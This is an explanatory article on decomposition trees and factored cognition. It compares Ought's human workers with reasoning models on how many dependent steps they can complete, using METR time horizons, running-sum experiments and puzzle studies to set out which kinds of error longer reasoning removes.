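# How reasoning models change the errors made at the nodes of decomposition trees

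## What a decomposition tree is and who answers its questions

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Someone breaks the question into subquestions, gives each to a different worker, and builds an answer from their responses. Any worker may split their subquestion again. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in the field began trying it around 2018 with human volunteers on short time limits. Language models later replaced the volunteers. The early models answered at once or after a few lines of working. Since late 2024, AI companies have also offered *reasoning models*, which write at length before they answer. Reasoning models may well fail in different places from hurried people, and the quality of the tree's final answer depends on the answers its workers give.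 No published study appears to have run the same tree with people and with reasoning models, so comparisons between the two rest on indirect evidence.

Some vocabulary, with an example. Ought, a nonprofit that ran most of the human experiments, used the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. That is the *root question*, the one at the top of the tree. One way to finish the job looks like this:

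```
What is 351 × 5019?            1,761,669
├── What is 300 × 5019?        1,505,700
│   └── What is 3 × 5019?         15,057
├── What is 50 × 5019?           250,950
└── What is 1 × 5019?              5,019
```

Each line is a *node*, which consists of a question and the work that goes into answering it. A separate *worker*, either a person or a single call to a model, handles each node and sees only what that node contains. The root worker here asks for three products and adds them. The worker on 3 × 5019 never sees the number 351. The *tree depth*, which is the number of levels of subquestions below the root, is two.

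Suppose the worker on 3 × 5019 drops a carry and returns 15,037. The worker above multiplies that by 100, and the root worker adds the results. No one else makes a mistake, but the tree's answer, 1,759,669, is wrong. Ought recognized early that a mistake at the root makes the final answer wrong, and that a mistake lower down can spread up the tree unless whoever uses the result is careful with it.

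### Factored cognition, and why anyone wanted to test it

Multiplication is easy to split into smaller tasks. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that much harder thinking can be split too, so that many workers who each see only a little can together solve problems none of them could take in whole. The thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In that time you may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that you see their replies immediately. You could clearly do more than you could alone. The question is then which problems would still be out of reach if every copy had 100 copies of its own, making 10,000 at the second level.

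If the levels go on without end, the result is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The idea comes from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose work Ought was building on. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can each consult further copies. Nobody can build this ideal, but a finite tree with a fixed number of calls to a worker approximates it.

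Alignment researchers are interested in decomposition partly because of a problem in training. Training a model on a task requires a way to tell good performance from bad, and no single person can do that well for tasks like setting economic policy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using decomposition to provide this training signal. A person, H, splits a question into pieces, several copies of the current model, X, answer them, and H combines the answers. If this team does even slightly better than X alone, X can learn by imitating it. H then leads a new team of copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. The paper calls this process iterated amplification and writes Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the team.

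Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as working out where a shuffle of 64 items sends a given item after up to 63 repetitions. The model learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so, as they acknowledged, the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Decomposition trees were also attractive because people can inspect their reasoning. A model that learns only from success or failure at a task may succeed through reasoning nobody has seen or approved. In a tree, the reasoning is written out as questions and answers, so a bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed one by one. Ought (2018) called this far from a guarantee but a much better place to start. The time limits are short for the same reason. If every worker leaves after 15 minutes,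 nobody can build up a private understanding, and all the information in the tree has to be written down. However, some thinking seems to need that build-up. Ought's example was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader can solve only because they have worked through the easier problems before it.

### What happened with human workers

Ought's standard worker, also called H, has 15 minutes per task. If the clock keeps running while H waits for subanswers, the entire tree has to finish within the root worker's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, H can keep thinking during the wait, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a new person take over after each subquestion, working only from the notes.

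The experiments used other limits. In Relay, which Ought described in its December 2018 update, programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each programmer had a strict limit of about ten minutes before passing notes and code to the next. In total, 98 people signed up, and they solved four of the 40 problems they tried, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours.

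That score is poor, but it is hard to say what it measures. Some players could not have solved the puzzles at all, and 15 of the 40 problems got fewer than five attempts. Players introduced bugs that later players inherited, and most took several rounds to learn that it was more useful to leave the next player in a better position than to get as far as possible themselves. Relay was also a chain rather than a tree, because players did not have to split the problem.

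Mosaic, a web app, did enforce the tree. Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Workers generally had 90 seconds per node. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with the tree, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought suspected that the time limit itself did harm by making everybody frantic, and became more interested in limiting how much a worker could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

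In 2019 Ought changed its participants' job from producing answers to judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who could read at most 650 characters and had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question created a new judging task for someone else. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never reached an answer at the root. Ought also found that skilled, well-trained participants still misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and it began looking into giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. In a later experiment on judging arguments one step at a time, participants disagreed widely about which steps were valid.

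The comparison has less human evidence behind it than the phrase "15-minute worker" suggests. Fifteen minutes was the specified time, but the people in Mosaic's trees worked under a 90-second limit or a character cap, and their trees often did not finish.

### The first model workers

Ought always intended machines to take over the work at the nodes. Its first attempts, in 2019, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split trivia questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended is the youngest?" The system answered the parts using Google searches and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation problems, such as "How many cells are in a very small frog?", GPT-2's decomposition matched the human one only 15% of the time.

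GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could split questions, answer them and combine the answers, though not well. The research group EleutherAI tested it on two kinds of arithmetic. The first was nested expressions, like (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which GPT-3 either answered at once or worked through in writing, stage by stage. The second was functions defined in terms of earlier functions, which branch into more and more separate calculations. For these, EleutherAI built a tree in which GPT-3 listed the values it needed, further calls to GPT-3 found them, and another call combined the results.

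| Levels of nesting | Expressions, answer at once | Expressions, steps written out | Functions, answer at once | Functions, tree of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Writing out the steps helps so much because a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or piece of a word it produces. If the answer has to come first, all the arithmetic must fit into that small amount, but a model that writes out its steps can read each result back and start the next step from there. To check that the gain did not come simply from extra computing, EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with blank spaces to the same length. Accuracy fell slightly, to 13.9% at the first level.

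The tree of calls improved on direct answers at every level but was still useless by the third. The prompt may be part of the reason, since the worked examples EleutherAI printed contain wrong intermediate values (4 × 8 appears as 35). But on multiple-choice word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22.5% whether or not it saw worked solutions, against 20% for guessing. EleutherAI guessed that single steps in those solutions were already too big. Splitting a problem helps a weak worker only if the pieces are small enough for that worker to handle, and someone has to find such a split.

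The relevant quantity is *reasoning depth*, the number of steps, each depending on the last, that a worker can complete inside one node at a stated success rate. A person with ten minutes and a sheet of paper can work through a nested expression, check the work and start again if they find a mistake. When GPT-3 answered directly, it got fewer than one in six expressions right at a single level of nesting.

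*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure that gives some idea of the size of the gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of 36 seconds, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*. Ought's worker had 25 times as long. The comparison is loose because the horizon comes mostly from software tasks and measures how long a task takes people, not how many dependent steps it contains.

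Builders of model trees therefore let their workers write out a little reasoning, called *chain of thought*. By 2023, researchers were instead asking what a tree could add to a model that already used chain of thought. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models that answered subquestions in separate contexts kept some, but not all, of chain of thought's performance gain.

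### What a reasoning model does differently

GPT-3 produced a chain of thought by continuing in the style of a few worked examples in its prompt. Unlike GPT-3, a reasoning model has also been trained with rewards for correct results. It starts as an ordinary language model, trained to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. Its developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with reasoning and a final answer. The program scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kind of text found in successful attempts more likely and the kind found in failures less likely. This process, repeated over many problems, is called reinforcement learning.

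The score usually depends only on the final answer, so training strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers. Some of these habits resemble what a careful person does with ten minutes, such as trying an approach, checking a result by another method, or abandoning an approach that isn't working. The text the model writes before its answer is its *reasoning trace*, which can run to many thousands of words. Given 351 × 5019, a reasoning model may well write down the three products and add them up within a single node. This is *internal decomposition*, in contrast to the *explicit decomposition* of the tree, where separate workers handle the parts.

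Ought's 2022 primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. A decomposition tree is process-based, but a reasoning model that answers its questions is mostly outcome-based, because it was trained on whether its answers were correct.

Reasoning models passed the 15-minute mark on METR's software tasks some time ago. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and since May 2026 it has warned that the tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But those figures are for agents that use tools over many rounds, so a worker's reasoning depth inside one node needs to be measured separately.

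### Error rate and error profile

Suppose two workers, Ann and Ben, each get 10% of their questions wrong. Ann's errors are random, so if she answered the same hundred questions again, she would miss about ten, but mostly different ones. Ben misses the same ten every time, perhaps because they all involve leap years and he has the rule wrong. This difference doesn't show up in a test that reports only the *error rate*.

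Ann and Ben differ in their *error profile*, which is how a worker's errors are distributed across kinds of error and across nodes. Ann makes *slips*, chance errors on steps she usually gets right. Ben has *hard steps*, which he gets wrong most of the time. If the questions are yes-or-no and each is asked three times, with the majority answer taken, Ann's error rate falls to 2.8%, because she has to slip at least twice to get the wrong answer (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028), while Ben's stays at 10%. But Ben is the better worker for any tree that doesn't involve leap years.

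The kinds of error can change even when the worker stays the same. In the EleutherAI experiment, 4.5% of GPT-3's written-out answers to problems with one level of nesting were malformed, for example because they were missing a step or had mismatched brackets. GPT-3 made more errors overall on the longer problems with three levels of nesting, and 46% of its written-out answers to those were malformed.

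Real workers are a mixture of Ann and Ben. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of voting Ought wanted for its human workers can help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those the agent always fails.

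## How many dependent steps a worker can manage inside one node

A worker is more likely to make an error in a node that requires a hundred calculations, each starting from the previous result, than in one that requires a single multiplication, and one error can spoil the answer. The longer the chain a worker can complete correctly, the less finely someone has to split the question.

A worker's reasoning depth at a success rate *s* is the largest *n* for which at least a fraction *s* of its attempts at *n* dependent steps succeed. One step depends on another if it cannot start until the other has produced its result. A question's longest chain of dependent steps can be shorter than its total number of steps, as in Ought's question about the youngest of Ernest Rutherford's schools. If he attended five schools, the worker has to list them, look up five founding dates and compare the dates,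 which makes seven steps. But the five lookups do not depend on one another, so the longest chain has three steps, and it would still have three if he had attended fifty schools. "Who taught the teacher of Rutherford's teacher?" also has a chain of three, and each additional "teacher" in the question makes the chain one step longer.

How many dependent steps a worker can manage also depends on the kind of step. A person who can add a hundred numbers without a mistake may lose track of a legal argument after four inferences, so a figure for reasoning depth applies only to a particular kind of work.

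Reasoning depth is easy to confuse with tree depth, trace length, knowledge and working time, which often rise along with it. Tree depth is the number of levels of subquestions. The multiplication tree had two, although each worker in it did only a step or two. If a reasoning model works out the whole product alone, the tree depth drops to zero and the chain of steps inside the one remaining node gets longer. Trace length is a poor guide to reasoning depth, since one model may add fifty numbers in 300 words while another takes 3,000 because it keeps checking. Knowledge is also separate from reasoning depth. Naming the capital of Burkina Faso takes one step, but a worker who doesn't know it cannot make up for that by reasoning longer. Working time can mislead as well, because a person may need an hour to find the notice period in a long contract but spend almost all of it reading.

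### From single steps to chains

Suppose a worker gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*<sup>n</sup>. To find the chain that the worker completes with probability *s*, set *p*<sup>n</sup> = *s* and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*). The length of the chain, H, is therefore

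H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If a worker is right 99% of the time on each step, the chance of getting every step right falls to one half after about 69 steps (ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 0.693 / 0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy per step, it takes 693 steps to fall that far.

| Success on each step (*p*) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
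| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the chain length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point on such a test, but it can finish chains about ten times as long.

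The columns differ as much as the rows. The 99.9% worker can manage 693 steps if nodes need to be right only half the time, but only ten if they need to be right 99% of the time.

Real workers break both assumptions. A worker who checks their work can do much better than the formula predicts. If a worker slips on 1% of steps but catches nine slips out of ten, and the checking introduces no new errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong and the number of steps the worker can manage rises from 69 to 693. A single hard step can make the success rate much lower. With nineteen steps at 99.9% accuracy and one at 10%, the success rate is just under 10%, and more care on the other nineteen can't raise it above 10%. A worker's accuracy may also drift as the chain goes on, which matters a good deal for some models.

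### A running sum with the plan supplied

A worker can fail at a long question by choosing the wrong steps, lacking a fact, or making a mistake in carrying out a correct step. To isolate the last kind of failure, which they call a failure of execution, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, and then a list of words. It had to look up each word and add its number to a running total. Each step consisted of one lookup and one addition.

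To measure how much a model could do in a single request, they gave it the entire list and searched for the longest list it summed correctly at least 80% of the time. The first two columns below give their results, and the other two are calculated from those results using the formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Implied steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models answering directly | 6 at most | 1 in 27 or worse | fewer than 1 |
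| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 17 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 98 |

The first row includes models as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. These models managed considerably more steps when they wrote them out, and reinforcement learning increased the number further. The most direct comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because R1 is the reasoning version of V3. V3 failed at even four steps when it answered directly, while R1 managed more than 100.

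The implied error rates count only mistakes that survive to the final answer, so a model that makes a mistake once in 500 steps and corrects most of them would look the same as one that hardly ever makes any. The difference doesn't matter to whoever uses the node's answer.

Sinha and colleagues tested only models, so the best available comparison with a person is a rough calculation. Suppose someone with pencil and paper needs five seconds to find a word and add its number. They would complete 180 steps in 15 minutes, and 18 in the 90 seconds that workers in Ought's Mosaic trees generally had. On that assumption, the models that answered directly managed far fewer steps than even the 90-second worker. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the 15-minute worker, and GPT-5's 2,176 steps would take a person three hours. The person would also have to be accurate, since an 80% chance of completing 180 steps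 correctly allows only about one uncorrected error per 800 steps.

Voting among many direct answers does not replace step-by-step reasoning. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B, a small Google model, answer directly many times and took the most common answer. Together, the answers used as much text as the model would have written when reasoning step by step. Voting improved the results only slightly, and they stayed far below those from step-by-step reasoning. A worker that cannot keep track of the dependent steps usually produces no correct answer for the vote to select.

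The figure of 2,176 measures how many steps a model completes reliably when it works in sequence. Treating it as a reasoning depth is a problem because sums do not have to be done in sequence. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, would take 12 rounds. In theory, a transformer could even learn to add such a list in a fixed number of internal stages, without writing anything down. A future model might therefore score well without working in sequence.

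For this reason, Sinha and colleagues tried a second task that replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), which the model had to multiply in order. Grouping still saves some time, but computer scientists generally believe that no fixed number of stages is enough for chains of every length. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, while reasoning models got substantially further. The step counts from the two tasks are not comparable, because each matrix step involves several lookups, multiplications and additions, but in both tasks models did better when they reasoned before answering.

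### What earlier mistakes do to later steps

The formula assumes that a worker is as reliable on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving the model one word at a time and having it report a new total after each. In this version, the model can't do the steps in parallel because it gets the next word only after it has answered. They used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without reasoning.

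All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. A worker that stayed 99% accurate on each word would get through 69 words before its chance of having made no errors fell to one half. Qwen3-32B, the best of these models, fell below one half within 15 words because its accuracy on each step declined as the task went on.

The model's context was getting longer, which often makes models do worse, and it also contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth word.

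When the record had no errors, the largest models were almost perfect, but the smaller ones still did worse on the hundredth word than on the first, so length alone does some harm. Ordinary models of every size also made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It plausibly happens because the models were trained to predict text, and a page of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total.

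When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy on the hundredth word stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The reason is unclear. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right rather than to continue the pattern. Or it may have helped that they started each answer with a new trace, with the old traces removed. Their traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models also lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues hid all but the most recent part of the record, which gives the second explanation some support. A decomposition tree similarly gives each worker a fresh context.

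Two details limit what the result means for a node. First, the test counts a step as correct if the model changes the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong, so the result shows that the reasoning models avoided further errors, not that they repaired earlier ones. Second, the false answers were in earlier turns of the conversation, whereas a reasoning model in a tree that makes an error early in its trace keeps reading that trace until it answers. The experiment did not test whether a model recovers from that kind of error.

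Telling models to check their work did not reliably help, and checking adds steps where the worker can also make errors. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total at each turn, Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

The running sum is an artificial task, and doing well on it does not guarantee success in longer work where the worker has to choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed attempts by AI agents at three more realistic sets of tasks, including general research questions and online shopping. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the set, resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeatedly rewording the same useless search. But the estimate relied on their own reading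 of other people's notes, and which step was wrong in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

### The puzzles that reasoning models could not finish

Another set of experiments from 2025 seems to point the other way. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river with limits on who may be left together, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

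The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized ones. The reasoning models could solve larger puzzles before failing, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model.

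Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models had the solution, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. On this view, the puzzles showed a failure to carry out a long plan rather than a failure to reason.

The formula makes the reply plausible for the Tower of Hanoi. Imagine a worker who knows the method perfectly, gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake.

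| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse at around ten disks. The rate of slips per move stays constant, but each added disk doubles the number of moves, so the chance of completing them all without a slip falls quickly.

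Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the solution did not help them, which fits this account if they already had the plan and were failing to execute it. But Shojaee and colleagues also found that performance was inconsistent from puzzle to puzzle, which does not fit. If only the number of moves mattered, a model should have about as much trouble with six disks as with fourteen checkers, since both need 63 moves. In some puzzles, such as the river crossing, the worker has to search for a sequence of moves that breaks no rule, and a single hard step in that search can stop a model long before slips would.

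The reasoning traces are even harder to explain by occasional slips. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. A worker who knew the plan and only slipped occasionally would write more for a longer puzzle. In many of the failed attempts, the models also settled on a wrong answer early and stayed with it for the rest of the trace. This closely resembles self-conditioning within a single trace, which the running-sum task did not test.

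The reply therefore rebuts the strongest reading of the collapse, that a score of zero on a long puzzle shows a model cannot reason. A person who can reason would not write out 1,023 moves in ten minutes either. But the reply does not show that every failure was a slip in execution. Both experiments used models from 2025, and today's models will fail at different points. The distinction between carrying out a plan and finding one will probably last longer than those results, and the running sum measured only how well models carry out a plan.

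### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Neither test involved people, so neither can compare a model directly with Ought's 15-minute worker. METR's time horizons come closer because they measure a task by how long an expert needs for it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports figures from METR's evaluation that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the formula for H would put the 80% figure at about 44 minutes. GPT-5's success rate fell more gradually with task length than that. A natural explanation is that some short tasks contained something GPT-5 could not do, while some long ones did not.

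METR uses a different curve that allows for this. In the version that METR (2026) set out in a research note, the horizon at success rate *s* is

T<sub>s</sub> = T<sub>50</sub> × (1/*s* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

where T<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give a β of about 0.81. Solving for a task of 15 minutes then gives a success rate of about 86%. That is a respectable score for a node, though not one that would let many nodes in a row go unchecked.

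The horizons have grown a great deal since then. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 160 times the 15 minutes that Ought's worker had.

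The comparison is fairer to the human side than it might seem. METR's experts came to each task with little background, much as a worker comes to a node, and they were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as a long one. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, which seems to be a chain of dependent steps, since each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which are the two ways of lengthening a chain in the formula.

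Still, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, especially in the range that matters here. METR's method assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without that assumption, estimating the shape of the curve from the data. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. On these tasks, a model that can do what takes a person 4 minutes is therefore close to doing what takes 15. Passing the 15-minute mark was a smaller advance than it appears, and the later increase from half an hour to five hours was a much bigger one. The estimate of 86% for GPT-5 also assumes a steady rise, so it is only approximate.

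The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In the November update, most of the human times are estimates. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing a working week by 2.3 still leaves 17 hours, so the conclusion that models have passed 15 minutes on METR's tasks still holds.

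The bigger doubt is whether those tasks resemble the questions in a tree. They mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, such as operating a computer and driving a car, and found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The agents in these tests also had tools. An agent that has to add 2,000 numbers can avoid the long chain of steps by writing a program. A worker in a tree can do the same only if its node includes a computer.

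Evidence from everyday work shows much weaker performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

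Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be for agents to succeed 80% of the time. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google; Faisal adjusts the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher than the companies' figures. Naam is a commentator with a case to make, and some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible for anyone. But if he is even roughly right, an agent that completes week-long clean software tasks half the time can complete messy tasks 80% of the time only when they are about as long as the 15-minute limit. Nobody has measured how often a person with 15 minutes would succeed at the same messy tasks, so these figures don't show that the person is ahead.

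### The questions for which the gap has closed

Models have caught up with the 15-minute worker on questions that only require carrying out a known procedure on facts contained in the node. These include long calculations, tracing a value through a program, and applying rules to a case they clearly cover. Models that answer directly managed at most six steps, while reasoning models managed hundreds or thousands by mid-2025. The 15-minute worker would regain the advantage only if the steps were of a very slow kind or the task demanded near-perfect reliability.

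It has very probably closed for self-contained technical problems too, even when the worker has to find the plan, provided there is a clear test of success. The evidence for this comes from agents with tools, and the margin is so large that errors in the human times hardly matter. The case is less certain for a worker without tools, because the puzzles show that a search for a plan can fail well before the worker runs out of room.

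Questions that call for judgment are different. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and the models are improving. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 came out borderline above METR's bar for designing tests, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Scoring an argument may take only a handful of steps, so too little reasoning depth is unlikely to be the main problem there. Scoring arguments is also close to what Ought asked its volunteers to do in 2019, when they had to decide which of two experts was being honest.

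## Which errors longer reasoning removes, leaves and adds

A worker can get the same node wrong for different reasons, and longer reasoning helps with some more than others. For example, a node might contain the question "A museum in Wellington rented a hall from 1 March 2021 to 31 August 2023 for $420 a month plus sales tax. How much did it pay in total?" The rental lasted 30 months, so the rent comes to $12,600, and New Zealand's 15% tax brings the total to $14,490. The table lists seven ways a worker could get this node wrong.

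| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The worker makes a chance error on a step it usually gets right | Adds the tax wrongly and answers $14,390 | The error usually disappears when the worker tries again |
| Lost intermediate result | The worker finds a value and later forgets or changes it | Finds 30 months, multiplies by 29 and answers $14,007 | The right value appears earlier in the trace |
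| Poor choice of approach | The worker carries out an unsuitable plan correctly | Counts 914 days, divides by 30 and answers $14,715 | The worker succeeds when someone supplies the method |
| Missing or false knowledge | The worker lacks a fact that the node does not contain, or has it wrong | Uses the 12.5% tax rate from before 2010 and answers $14,175 | The worker succeeds when someone supplies the fact |
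| Misreading | The worker correctly answers a different question | Leaves out the tax and answers $12,600 | The worker restates the question wrongly when asked |
| Overthinking | The worker keeps reasoning past the useful point and does worse for it | Reaches $14,490, decides the last month doesn't count and answers $14,007 | The worker succeeds when someone stops it earlier |
| Answering a larger question | The worker adds conclusions nobody asked for | Answers $14,490 and advises the museum to buy a hall | The answer is fine once someone deletes the rest |

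Two of these workers answer $14,007, so identifying the kind of error requires reading the trace, or changing the node and running it again. A worker can also make more than one kind of error, since one that lacks a fact may reason for pages and then make one up.

The studies below all tested models on separate questions, not in decomposition trees. Each question is similar to a node, so the results probably apply to nodes too, but nobody has checked.

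### Slips and lost results

The running-sum experiment did not show whether long reasoning lets a model solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of longer reasoning by removing the reasoning trace. They took a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 and filled its reasoning block with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking. The model then went straight to a worked solution, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

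With one attempt per problem, the short version did worse on most of the mathematics and programming tests. On two sets of formal proofs, it did equally well with less than a third of the text. Ma and colleagues then allowed more attempts, up to 64 on the smaller tests, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap closed on every test. Long reasoning had mostly helped the model to usually solve problems that it already solved occasionally, as you would expect if it removes slips but leaves hard steps as hard as before.

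The advantage also depends on how much the model is allowed to write. When Ma and colleagues limited both versions to about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a set of competition problems, the short version got 51.3% right and the long version 28.9%, probably because the long version was often still exploring when it had to answer. A tree that limits each worker's output could have the same problem.

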